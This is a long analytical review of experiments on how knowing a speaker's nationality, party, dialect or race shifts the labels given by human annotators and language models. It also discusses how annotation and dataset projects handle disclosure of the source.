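In *Social Expectations and Intelligibility of Arabic-Accented Speech in Noise*, Fiedler, Keller and Hanulíková kept the accent constant by playing everyone the same voice. A Syrian man who had been learning German for about ten months read out short sentences such as "My house was at the end of the street", and the researchers added background noise. They told 16 German listeners that he came from Syria, 16 that he came from Portugal, and 16 only that he came from a foreign country. The listeners wrote down what they heard.

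Listeners who thought the speaker was Syrian got 31.6% of the words wrong, compared with 20.6% in the Portugal group and 24.6% in the group given no country. The Syria group did significantly worse than each of the other two, and those two did not differ significantly. All three groups knew the speaker was foreign, so foreignness alone cannot explain the gap. The experiment took place in January 2016, soon after large numbers of Syrian refugees had reached Germany, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest that listeners expected a Syrian to speak worse German. But listeners would have made the same errors if they had put in less effort. The researchers also tested each group together over a loudspeaker, so any difference between the three sessions could look like an effect of what listeners were told about the speaker's origin.

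Asking listeners only for their opinions of the speaker would not have revealed the effect. The groups did not differ significantly in how likeable or trustworthy they found him, and the Syria group gave him the highest average score for comprehensibility, 3.3 out of 5.

A cue that a speaker is foreign can also help listeners understand them. Fiedler and colleagues describe an experiment by McGowan in which listeners transcribed Chinese-accented English more accurately when they saw a Chinese face than when they saw a white one, perhaps because the face prepared them for the accent.

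Two other experiments on speech measured ratings rather than attention, and their results conflict. In *Labels Speak Volumes*, Calkins, Puhacheuskaya and colleagues analysed ratings by 81 native speakers of Canadian English, who scored the accents in 32 recordings from 1 (not at all foreign) to 7 (very foreign). Participants first rated recordings with no label, then others introduced with "This speaker is a Canadian", "a new Canadian" or "an immigrant", in an order that varied between participants. They rated accents as significantly stronger with the labels "immigrant" and "new Canadian" than with no label, while "Canadian" made no significant difference.

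The unlabelled recordings always came first, so ratings could have risen over time for reasons unrelated to the labels. That drift should also have raised the ratings under "Canadian", unless that label lowered them by a similar amount. Comparing "immigrant" directly with "Canadian" would avoid the problem, but Calkins and colleagues report a direct comparison only between "immigrant" and "new Canadian", whose ratings did not differ significantly.

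The other experiment, reported in *Searching for the "native" speaker* (Brown, Tusmagambet and colleagues, 2023), found no effect from praising or criticising non-native speakers before listeners rated them. It used the same 40 recordings of French speakers as a 2019 study by Reid, Trofimovich and O'Brien. That study had reported that a casual remark from the experimenter, praising or criticising a French speaker's English, changed the ratings given by 60 English speakers in Montreal. Oddly, younger listeners became more lenient even after the criticism. The 2023 experiment had 189 online listeners from 12 countries. Before the task, some heard a recorded message criticising non-native speakers, some heard one praising them, and a control group heard only a thank-you and brief instructions.

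Neither message significantly changed any of the five ratings, which covered accent, comprehensibility, pronunciation errors, intonation and flow. All the estimated effects were under 30 points on a 1,000-point scale. The margins of error allow for a modest effect, but one much above 70 points is unlikely.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the original effect may have depended on Montreal's language politics or on hearing the remark in person. They also say that some of their listeners may not have attended to the message. The failure to replicate does not contradict Lev-Ari and Keysar, because listeners can miss details without changing their opinion of an accent. But it is a reason to be cautious in applying laboratory results to annotation, since many annotators are also paid strangers working online in different countries.

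### Written text

Text has no accent to decipher, so it tests expectations more cleanly. Brehm, Jackson and Miller (2019), in *Speaker-specific processing of anomalous utterances*, showed identical sentences to 120 native English speakers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website. The sentences appeared as emails from writers such as "Madison Parker", who spoke standard American English, or "María Pérez", who spoke English as a second language. A photo and a 12-second voice clip introduced each writer.

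Some sentences contained a grammatical error, as in "The sign on the taxis actually were lit up brightly". Readers then had to say whether there was more than one sign. The literal answer is no, but a reader who mentally corrects "sign" to "signs" says yes. If people took in less of a foreigner's wording, they might depart from the literal meaning more often with María's sentences than with Madison's.

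Overall, they did not. The writer's background mattered only in combination with the type of sentence:

- When just one of the two clues was plural ("taxis was" or "taxi were"), readers gave more non-literal answers for the standard American writers.
- When both were plural ("taxis were"), they gave more for the second-language writers.
- For a different kind of muddle, "without her headphones off", the writer made no detectable difference.

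Brehm and colleagues think that readers treat a second-language writer's plural endings as weaker evidence of meaning. That fits Lev-Ari and Keysar's idea that people rely less on the exact form of foreigners' language, but in this study relying less on form sometimes led to more literal answers. The evidence is also fragile, since the combined pattern lost statistical significance (p = 0.09) when the researchers left out a third of the grammatical items. In a second experiment, readers also gave fewer non-literal answers for writers from rural Pennsylvania than for standard speakers when the verb was wrongly plural, so readers can adjust to writers who aren't foreign.

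These readers had a reason to read carefully because they faced a question after every sentence. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014) studied employers who could choose not to read. The researchers answered Czech job advertisements with emails from fictitious applicants, randomly assigning each a Czech-majority, Vietnamese or Roma name. Each email linked to a CV, and they recorded which employers opened it.

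Employers opened 63.3% of the CVs from the applicant with the majority name and 47.5% from the one with the Vietnamese name (p = 0.03). In Germany, where the researchers made the CV link return an error, 31% of employers wrote back to ask for the CV when the applicant had a German name and 19% when the name was Turkish. But Czech landlords opened the personal websites of more minority applicants (41%) than majority applicants (33%), although they invited fewer minority applicants to view the flat.

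Bartoš and colleagues explain the reversal with a model in which reading costs effort. The reader's estimate of an applicant is

estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × m

where m is the average quality the reader expects from the applicant's group, y is what the application reveals, and w, between 0 and 1, is the attention the reader pays. The reader accepts applicants whose estimate exceeds some threshold. Reading is worth the effort only if it might change the decision, so attention falls as m moves further from the threshold in either direction. Employers reject most applicants and see little point in reading about someone they already expect to reject. Landlords accept most applicants, and look harder at the ones they doubt.

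The model predicts that employers would open the CVs of Roma applicants less often than those of majority applicants, but they opened them about as often (66%). Jobs and flats also differ in ways other than selectivity. The names signalled ethnic minorities within a country rather than writers living abroad.

The model implies that annotators could pay more attention to a post labeled as foreign. Most posts are harmless, so annotators usually answer "not offensive." An annotator who expects foreigners to be ruder would have more reason to check their posts before giving that answer, and one who expects them to be politer would have less. The invented annotators read only 70% of foreign posts closely, but real annotators could as easily read foreign posts more closely than domestic ones.

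### Measuring annotators' attention

None of these experiments measured attention while people labelled training data. Bartoš and colleagues come closest, because they randomised the name and recorded reading effort, but their readers were choosing employees and tenants. A study of annotators could randomly attribute each post to a home writer, a foreign writer or nobody, and combine several measures:

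- Reading time. The website could record how long each post stays on screen, or reveal it one word at a time, as Brehm and colleagues did. Speed is an imperfect guide, however. Zhou and Christianson (2015), in *I "hear" what you're "saying*, tracked readers' eyes and found that people who imagined a speaker's voice read faster for a fast speaker than for a slow one. An annotator might therefore read a foreigner's post slowly without reading it more carefully.
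- Planted errors. Researchers could ask annotators to report mistakes and insert some into the posts. Spelling or grammar mistakes would be a poor choice, because annotators may expect them from a foreign writer and let them pass. A contradiction, such as a trip to Paris that becomes a trip to Rome, would be better.
- Recall questions. After several posts, annotators could choose which of two wordings they had read. This is closest to Lev-Ari and Keysar's test. The first question may make people read the remaining posts more carefully, so the questions should be rare or come at the end.
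- Repeat labelling. Annotators could label some posts again days later, with the same source label. In the invented example, they would give two different answers for 18% of the offensive home posts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 42% of the offensive foreign posts (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). They would never change their answer on a harmless post, so the repeated set should contain plenty of offensive ones. A settled prejudice would instead produce the same answer twice.

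Researchers could adapt Bartoš and colleagues' method directly by hiding part of a post behind an optional "read more" button. If the insult is in the hidden part, they can see whether an annotator who missed it opened that part.

It is safer to keep every label, and to report the effect of the country on attention separately from its effect on the labels, than to discard the labels of annotators who fail these checks and look for prejudice in the rest. Discarding them would undo the random assignment. If a foreign source label makes some people stop reading, those who still pass the checks on foreign posts will be more conscientious on average than those who pass on home posts, and comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the country with a difference between people.

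## Telling annotators who is speaking

A few experiments have told some annotators who was speaking and shown others only the text. The results are relevant to every annotation project, since each must decide whether to identify the speaker. The experiments with human annotators named political parties or drew attention to dialect and race, not countries. The experiments that named countries used language models, which now do much of the labelling that people used to do.

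### Party names on immigration statements

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten annotators 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed any party names, then inserted one of four at random or left the statement without one. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The other three parties were the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP and the FPÖ, a populist radical-right party. Annotators decided whether each statement was positive about immigration and multiculturalism, negative, or neutral or unclear. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) describe this procedure in *LLMs as annotators*, and later repeated it with language models.

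The ten annotators produced 2,000 labels, about 400 for each party and 400 for statements with no party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers reanalysed these labels. Their coefficients can be converted into odds ratios, which compare the odds of a more positive label for a statement with a party name to the odds for the same statement without one.

| Party named | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 2.6 | 1.8 to 3.9 |
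| SPÖ | 0.99 | 0.67 to 1.47 |
| ÖVP | 1.01 | 0.68 to 1.49 |
| FPÖ | 0.47 | 0.32 to 0.70 |

If annotators would call a statement positive half the time with no party attached, they would call it positive about 72% of the time with the Greens' name and 32% with the FPÖ's. The paper's abstract reverses the FPÖ result, giving it as fewer anti-immigration labels, but the coefficients in the appendix and the reanalysis both show more negative labels. The names of the two mainstream parties made no detectable difference, but their intervals are wide. The SPÖ's name could have moved the 50% to anywhere between 40% and 59%.

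The annotators were judging what a statement conveyed, not whether they agreed with it, so a party's name could influence them even if they didn't like the Greens or dislike the FPÖ. They may have treated the party as a clue to the statement's meaning. That would also explain why the names that affected their judgments were those of the parties with the most distinctive views on immigration.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer conclude that annotators fall back on the party when a statement is ambiguous. The figures in their online appendix only partly support this. The next table compares the effect of each party's name with that of the SPÖ's, measured on the model's underlying scale from negative to positive.

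| Type of statement | Greens | ÖVP | FPÖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly negative | 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.46 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| Clearly positive | 0.64 | −0.11 | −0.68 |

The Greens and FPÖ effects are smallest in the middle row, although none of the differences from the top row is statistically significant. If annotators gave the party more weight when they were unsure, these effects should be largest there.

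The conclusion can still hold for the labels themselves, because the same influence changes more labels when a statement could easily be labeled either way. Naming the Greens would raise the chance of a positive label from 50% to 72%, but a chance that was already 95% would rise only to 98%. A dataset builder should therefore expect most of the changed labels to be on ambiguous texts, although the source may also influence annotators when a text is clear.

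This experiment on party names is the closest existing model for a test of country labels. Participants did an ordinary annotation task, sorting short texts into categories by following written instructions. The researchers assigned the names at random and included a control condition, which the experiment on English clinicians lacked, so they could see which way each name shifted the annotations. They also tested several parties, and the SPÖ and ÖVP results suggest that naming a party does little by itself.

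A country label would probably have a smaller effect on judgements of offensiveness. A party's name is a much better guide to its views on immigration than a writer's country is to whether a post is an insult. The party names were also part of the sentence, where annotators could hardly miss them, whereas a country would usually appear beside the post. Ten annotators are too few to show how much people differ in their use of information about the source. Everyone also saw a mixture of conditions, so the party names may have influenced the labels in the control condition too.

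### Prompting annotators to think about dialect and race

Telling annotators who is speaking can also be a remedy for bias. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In both, tweets with words typical of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans.

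The researchers suspected that annotators were misreading the dialect, so they collected new labels for 1,351 tweets on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with five annotators per tweet in each of three conditions. The 110 annotators in the control group saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw the dialect an AI system had assigned to the tweet and were told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The remaining 81 saw the tweet and the author's likely race, which the system had inferred from the dialect.

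The results for tweets in African American English were:

| Condition | Could offend anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to you: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

With "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average rating for offence to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both prompted groups. For offence to the annotator, only the race prompt made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

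The prompts identified the speaker, but they also told annotators that certain words, such as the suffix "-ass", are harmless in African American English. The worked examples in the race condition included two tweets by Black authors, both marked as not toxic. Annotators could therefore have given fewer "offensive" labels because they followed the instructions, not because they knew the author's race. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no annotator received only the author's race or only the advice, although people often cite the result as evidence that knowing the speaker makes annotators fairer.

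Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. About three quarters of them were white, and the screen had just drawn their attention to race. The researchers describe using separate sets of workers for the three conditions but don't describe assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the race condition, 81 people supplied more than 6,700 labels, about 83 each, so a few unusually lenient people would have considerable influence.

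Even so, the control group's labels are a poor standard for judging accuracy. These annotators were not told the author's race, but they could still see the dialect, and a low opinion of its speakers could still affect their labels. They also lacked the information about the author that might have corrected their judgment.

A follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), looked at the annotators' own beliefs. In the first study, 641 people in the US rated 15 posts, some expressing prejudice against Black people, some in African American English and some merely vulgar. The study also measured their views on race, free speech and tradition. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post.

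Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the prejudiced posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). The links between beliefs and ratings were much weaker for posts in African American English. In the first study, racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating these posts as racist, and no belief or identity was significantly linked to finding them offensive. In the second, conservative annotators rated them as somewhat more offensive. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts in either study.

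So hiring more Black annotators would not necessarily have solved the problem in the 2019 datasets. Race is a rough guide to whether someone knows a dialect, so a project that needs people who understand one should test for that directly. The follow-up also raises the possibility that telling annotators the speaker's race could make some more careful and others more hostile, depending on their beliefs. No experiment here has settled whether this happens, and an average over all annotators would hide the difference.

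### Asking annotators about their own lives first

An annotation task can also remind annotators of their own background. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, recruited 104 residents of the US and Canada to label ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Roughly half had direct experience of their topic, which for immigration meant having moved to the country where they lived.

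Before labelling, some annotators in each group read a short scenario, such as a heated town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants, and a chatbot asked them up to five questions about their experiences. The chatbot turned their answers into a first-person account, which stayed available while they worked. The control group labelled the posts without these steps and answered questions about their background afterwards.

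Everyone rated ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) and rated how relevant their identity or experience felt to each one. The immigration posts included "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." The researchers wrote the posts so that any harmful meaning could be denied, but readers with different backgrounds would be likely to disagree about them.

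Across all three topics, average harm ratings were 3.12 after the interview and 2.78 in the control group (p = 0.029). The immigration results were:

| Immigration posts | Control | After the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the annotator (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 3.36 |
| Harm (1 to 5) | about 2.75 | about 3.09 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.082 | 0.096 |

The harm figures are estimates calculated from the overall averages and the averages for the other topics. The same calculation reproduces the published relevance scores.

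The immigration results don't fit the researchers' main conclusion very well. They take lower agreement among annotators after the interview as evidence that it brings out different perspectives. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance, agreement fell for religion (0.103 to 0.001) and gender (0.130 to 0.031), but rose slightly for immigration. Immigration also had the smallest increase in relevance of any topic. It already felt relevant to the control group, so the interview had less to bring to mind.

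Of the 56 people in the immigration group, 18 migrants and 18 non-migrants had the interview, and 10 of each did not. Groups of ten are too small to show whether the interview affects migrants and non-migrants differently. The overall rise in harm ratings is also uncertain for this topic, because a gap that gives p = 0.029 with groups of 60 and 44 would give roughly 0.12 with groups of 36 and 20, if people's ratings vary by the same amount. Munir and colleagues also used the immigration scenario as their pilot and were still adjusting the chatbot's rules as the data came in.

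The interview may have activated more than the annotators' own experience. In a close reading of 12 interviews, the researchers found that 5 of the resulting accounts contained something the participant's words did not support. Annotators who have just discussed discrimination or migration may also guess that the researchers want them to notice harm.

For projects that want to know how people label by default, a sensible precaution is to ask about nationality and migration after the labelling, as was done with the control group. Asking first may influence the labels.

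### Language models given the same party names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the Austrian statements and the original instructions to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Because a model can start afresh each time, all four labelled all 200 statements under all five conditions. The researchers repeated the exercise ten times to check consistency.

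On average, the models moved in the same direction as people:

- The Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points.
- The SPÖ's name raised it by 6.7 points.
- The FPÖ's name lowered it by 15.9 points and raised the chance of a negative label by 17.2.
- The ÖVP's name also made labels more negative, though by less than the FPÖ's.

The two mainstream parties had no detectable effect on the human annotators. Part of this contrast with the models could come from more precise estimates, since the models saw every statement with every party's name and the people did not. But other comparisons also suggest that the models relied more heavily on the party. When a statement already seemed negative and carried the FPÖ's name, the models called it negative almost every time, while people did so about 80% of the time. When GPT-4o saw the SPÖ's name, it changed 18% of its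 neutral labels to positive and none to negative. People changed similar shares in each direction, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a party effect.

This bias is worse for a dataset when it comes from a model than when it comes from people, because a single model applies much the same bias to every label. Running the model again hardly helps; the Llama models gave almost identical answers on all ten runs.

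Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove its influence, and the names of the two left-leaning parties produced even more positive labels than before. But the effect depended on the topic. In a second test, which used 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects, changing the named party made no systematic difference. A party's name seems to matter when the model strongly associates that party with a particular position.

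All four models are now old, and the test covers only one country's politics, in German. More recent models might ignore a party name when asked to, but newer tests with countries give little reason to think they would.

### Language models told the speaker's nationality

The largest test of nationality is in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, from vaccination to the status of Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 100% under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the US, to an unnamed AI model, or to one of the four models.

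Without a source, the models agreed with the statements and with each other, and average scores were generally above 90%. When they believed that "a person from China" had written the same statements, all four gave lower scores. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, 6.2 points. The effect was much larger for politics and international relations:

| Model | Change when attributed to a person from China |
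|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Germani and Spitale think this is more like a mistaken shortcut than hostility to Chinese people. They think the models treat a government's position as the position of its people, and score a statement lower when it doesn't fit. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

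In some cases, models agreed less with statements attributed to other nationalities, which supports this explanation. Grok gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", because the statement did not match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people (up 1.2 points) and slightly less with those attributed to Americans (down 1.5). On environmental topics, the researchers saw no bias against statements attributed to Chinese people.

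The explanation works less well for public health, where scores for Chinese speakers also fell but the expected Chinese view is less clear. A model's stated reasons may also not be the cause of its score. China was the only non-Western country in the test, so the results can't show whether scores would fall as much for a speaker from India or Nigeria.

The starting scores are also high, so this design detects penalties more easily than bonuses. A statement that gets 95% without a source can gain at most five points but can lose up to 95. Agreement is also a different judgement from offensiveness, but a model that labels posts as "reasonable" or "misleading" could easily make the same substitution and instead judge how well the opinion fits the nationality.

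*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found similar effects in newer models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat scored two technical policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, from 0 to 100. Each policy was backed by the US, the EU, China or Russia. The table gives the average score with Western backing minus the average with Chinese or Russian backing.

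| Model | Score only | Score with a short justification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 22 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 | 20 |

Asking for a justification shifted Gemini's and DeepSeek's judgements in opposite directions. Developers who ask a model to explain its labels in order to catch bias could therefore introduce new bias or reduce existing bias.

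The experiment is small. Chupilkin ran each combination ten times, which shows how consistent the models are on these two policies but not whether the gaps would appear on others. Every version named a backer, so the gaps could come partly from Western support raising the scores, not only from Chinese or Russian support lowering them. A government's backing for a cybersecurity system may also be a legitimate reason for concern, whereas a reader can infer little about whether a stranger's argument is sound from their nationality.

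### Whether to hide or show the speaker

Telling annotators who is speaking can help them interpret the text, because the same words can mean different things depending on who says them. In "I was so pissed last night", "pissed" usually means drunk in Britain and angry in the US. But annotators who know the source may also settle on a label before they have read the text. Both effects can occur in the same dataset, and showing the source can even make individual labels more accurate while making the dataset worse.

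Suppose annotators must decide whether 200 ambiguous statements favour immigration, 100 from the Greens and 100 from the FPÖ. The writers meant 60 of the Greens' statements and 40 of the FPÖ's to be favourable. Annotators guess at random when they can't see the party, but when they can, they label every Green statement favourable and every FPÖ statement unfavourable.

| | Labels that are correct | Measured gap between the parties |
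|---|---|---|
| Party hidden | 50% | 0 points |
| Party shown | 60% | 100 points |
| Writers' own intentions | 100% | 20 points |

Showing annotators the writer's party raises accuracy by ten points, but it also makes the measured gap between the parties five times the true one. A researcher who used these labels to study the parties would mostly be measuring the annotators' existing beliefs. The same thing can happen with nationality. If annotators judge doubtful posts by assuming that writers from one country are ruder, the labels will appear to confirm that assumption, and a filter trained on them may learn to treat that country's spelling and slang as signs of rudeness.

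Context is most likely to correct a misreading when it explains words the annotator would not otherwise understand. African American English is the clearest case, although we can't tell from Sap and colleagues' experiment how much of the correction came from knowing the speaker. Annotators are most likely to rely on a stereotype instead of the text when the text is vague and they already hold opinions about its source. Examples include immigration statements with an FPÖ label and statements about Taiwan from a Chinese speaker. Knowing the speaker's nationality probably has much less effect on how annotators read a joke about the weather.

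The experiments that measure a source's influence on labels cannot show whether knowing the source makes the labels more accurate. They assign sources at random, so many are false, and they have no independent record of what the speaker meant. To test accuracy, researchers would need posts whose authors had explained their meaning. They would tell some annotators the author's true country and tell the others nothing about the author. For offensiveness, which the author's intention doesn't settle, they could compare the labels with those of people who know the dialect well.

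An annotation project can often explain what words mean without identifying the speaker. A note that "-ass" is a harmless intensifier in this dialect, or that "pissed" here means drunk, reveals little about the author's opinions. Earlier messages in the conversation can also make the meaning clear. An experiment could compare this approach with identifying the speaker by showing one group only the post, a second the post and the speaker's background, a third the post and the note, and a fourth all three. If the note alone produced the same change in labels as the note and background together, there would be little reason to reveal the speaker.

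Until someone runs that test, hiding nationality and explaining unfamiliar language is the safer default, particularly for political topics. The choice should also match how the system will be used. A filter that receives only text cannot learn that a phrase is friendly from one speaker and hostile from another. If annotators know the speaker and the filter does not, its training data will contain identical posts with contradictory labels. A project that needs to show the speaker can withhold the source from a random share of posts and publish both sets of labels, so that later users can measure the effect of showing it.

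There is little excuse for not checking whether a language model's labels depend on the source. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's work, recommends asking each question twice, with and without the source. A longer version on idw, a German science news service, also suggests making the model score against fixed criteria such as evidence and logic. That may help, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it, because a direct instruction to ignore the party failed. Labeling each text twice at least identifies the texts on which the source changed the answer, and a person who has not seen the source can then review those.

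## The same posts labelled in different countries

Hiding the speaker's nationality does not remove any effect of the annotator's own nationality. To measure that effect, researchers give the same texts to people in several countries and compare their labels. They cannot assign nationality at random, so a difference between two countries may come from anything that distinguishes the people hired in each, including their age, how well they know English and which website recruited them.

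### Early comparisons

Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, had two Indian linguists mark 2,278 tweets and 5,854 forum posts from the US as sarcastic or not. American annotators had already labelled both sets. On the tweets, the linguists agreed more with each other (kappa 0.69) than with the American labels (kappa about 0.52).

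The linguists took the tweet "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" at face value because they did not think of a long commute or a lost job. Another tweet celebrated working while the sun was out, and they could not tell whether sunshine was meant to be a good thing, since in India it might not be.

But they also differed from each other. On the forum posts, one person's labels had a kappa of 0.57 with the American labels, and the other's had 0.29. Two people are too few to separate the effect of nationality from personal habit.

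Joshi and colleagues then trained classifiers on the Indian labels and tested them against the American ones. On the tweets, accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 80.5% for a classifier trained on American labels. On the forum posts, it was 79.4%, compared with 83.9%. They correctly describe the loss as statistically insignificant, but accuracy fell on both datasets and the test was too weak to rule out a real loss.

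Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) used far more annotators in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*. They reanalysed Wikipedia comments, each with about ten labels, and kept those that both native and non-native English speakers had judged.

| Share of comments flagged as | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A personal attack | 20.0% | 14.4% |
| Aggressive | 23.2% | 16.1% |
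| Toxic | 16.9% | 11.8% |

First language is only a rough stand-in for country. Annotators over 30 also flagged roughly three percentage points more comments than younger ones, so labels from two countries could differ just because one country's annotators were older.

### Five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts, to compare countries directly. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly North American dataset and collected 150 each for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. They found the new posts by asking residents which groups attract abuse in their country and what people call those groups, then searching local Reddit forums and comments on news videos.

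Five annotators from each of the four countries and five from the US labelled each post as hate speech or not, and the majority vote became that country's label. In all, 1,061 people took part. The instructions asked them to "think how the people from your nationality would think". This may have exaggerated the differences, because annotators could answer with a stereotype of their compatriots instead of their own reaction.

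All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, one country disagreed with the other four, and the rest split three to two. Each country's label came from only five people, and two groups of five from the same country would also disagree sometimes. To estimate how often, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring country, and repeated this 100,000 times.

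| Panels compared | Posts given the same label |
|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
| Britain and the US | about 82% |
| Two random groups | about 81% |
| Average of all ten pairs of countries | 78.8% |
| Britain and Singapore | about 77% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

In CREHate, random groups of annotators disagreed on about 19% of posts and pairs of countries disagreed on about 21%, so nationality added two percentage points on average. It added seven between Singapore and South Africa. These gaps are too large to be chance, but most of the disagreement would have appeared regardless of the annotators' nationality. A better baseline would compare two separate panels from the same country, which would take ten annotators per country instead of five.

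Lee and colleagues also report that countries agreed less the further apart they were on an index of cultural distance (a correlation of −0.66, p = 0.039). This is weak evidence because there are only ten pairs of countries, and the pairs are not independent, since each country appears in four of them.

The index places Singapore 2.2 to 3.8 from the other four countries and every other pair less than 0.5 apart, so the correlation mostly reflects Singapore. Among Singapore's four pairs, the one with South Africa is the closest culturally but had the lowest agreement.

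To find out why countries disagreed, two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned each a likely reason. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% and subjectivity for 37.5%. The most common specific reason was sarcasm, as in "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" The second was what they call personal bias, which they inferred from a post's topic, such as politics or Covid-19, rather than from the politics or religion annotators had reported. This finding therefore shows only that countries often split over divisive topics.

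#### Posts from the annotator's own country

CREHate has posts from four countries and annotators from the same four, so it could be used to test whether people judge posts from their own country differently. Lee and colleagues report this comparison only for the "I don't know" option.

| Posts from | Australian annotators | British | Singaporean | South African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.8% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
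| Britain | 5.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Singapore | 8.8% | 10.4% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| South Africa | 14.0% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 4.3% |

Each group most often understood posts from its own country, though Singaporeans understood British posts almost as often. These results measure comprehension, so they do not show whether people were more lenient towards compatriots.

Comparing how often each country called its own posts hateful would be misleading, because judgments from the home country helped determine which posts were included. Before the main round, two annotators from the post's own country judged each candidate, and the researchers kept equal numbers of posts with zero, one and two votes for "hate". This selection could make home annotators look harsher or more lenient than foreign ones even if they were neither.

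The irony corpus with annotators from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the US allows a cleaner test, because nobody chose its posts based on how compatriots judged them. In *MultiPICo*, Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024) took the replies that most annotators from one country called ironic and scored how much those annotators differed from the other four countries' annotators. A score of 1 means that each side agreed internally and contradicted the other. Indian annotators scored 0.50 on Indian replies and 0.35 to 0.39 on the rest. None of the other four nationalities scored highest on replies from its own country. There is little sign of a general own-country effect, since the average score across all five nationalities is 0.39 for replies from home and 0.37 for replies from abroad. The test is crude because each reply had only about five labels, and often only one annotator came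 from a given country.

#### Classifiers trained on one country's labels

Lee and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each country's labels and compared the classifiers' predictions on posts held back for testing. Pairs of classifiers agreed on an average of 82.1% of these posts. Agreement was 85.7% on the North American posts and 76.4% on those collected for the other four countries. The classifier trained on American labels labelled the post "Out of all the immigrants how many are gonna go back home?" as "not hate", while the other four labelled it as "hate".

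Some of this variation would occur between any two training runs, so the experiment also needed to compare classifiers trained on the same country's labels. Training one classifier on all countries' labels, each tagged by country, raised scores by up to 8.2 points over single-country training. Part of that gain could come from having five times as many labels.

GPT-4, which had no training on CREHate's labels, matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean ones on 74.7%. When asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", it matched the Singaporean labels slightly less often, on 73.3% of posts. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may adapt better.

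### Eight regions and six moral values

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, Oceania, the Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere (China and countries it has influenced). Between 516 and 554 people came from each region.

Within each region, the researchers capped men, women and people aged 18 to 30 at 60% of annotators each, and aimed for at least 15% aged 50 or over. They came close to these targets, but people aged 50 or over made up 26% of annotators in Oceania and only 10% in sub-Saharan Africa, so the regions being compared still differ somewhat in age.

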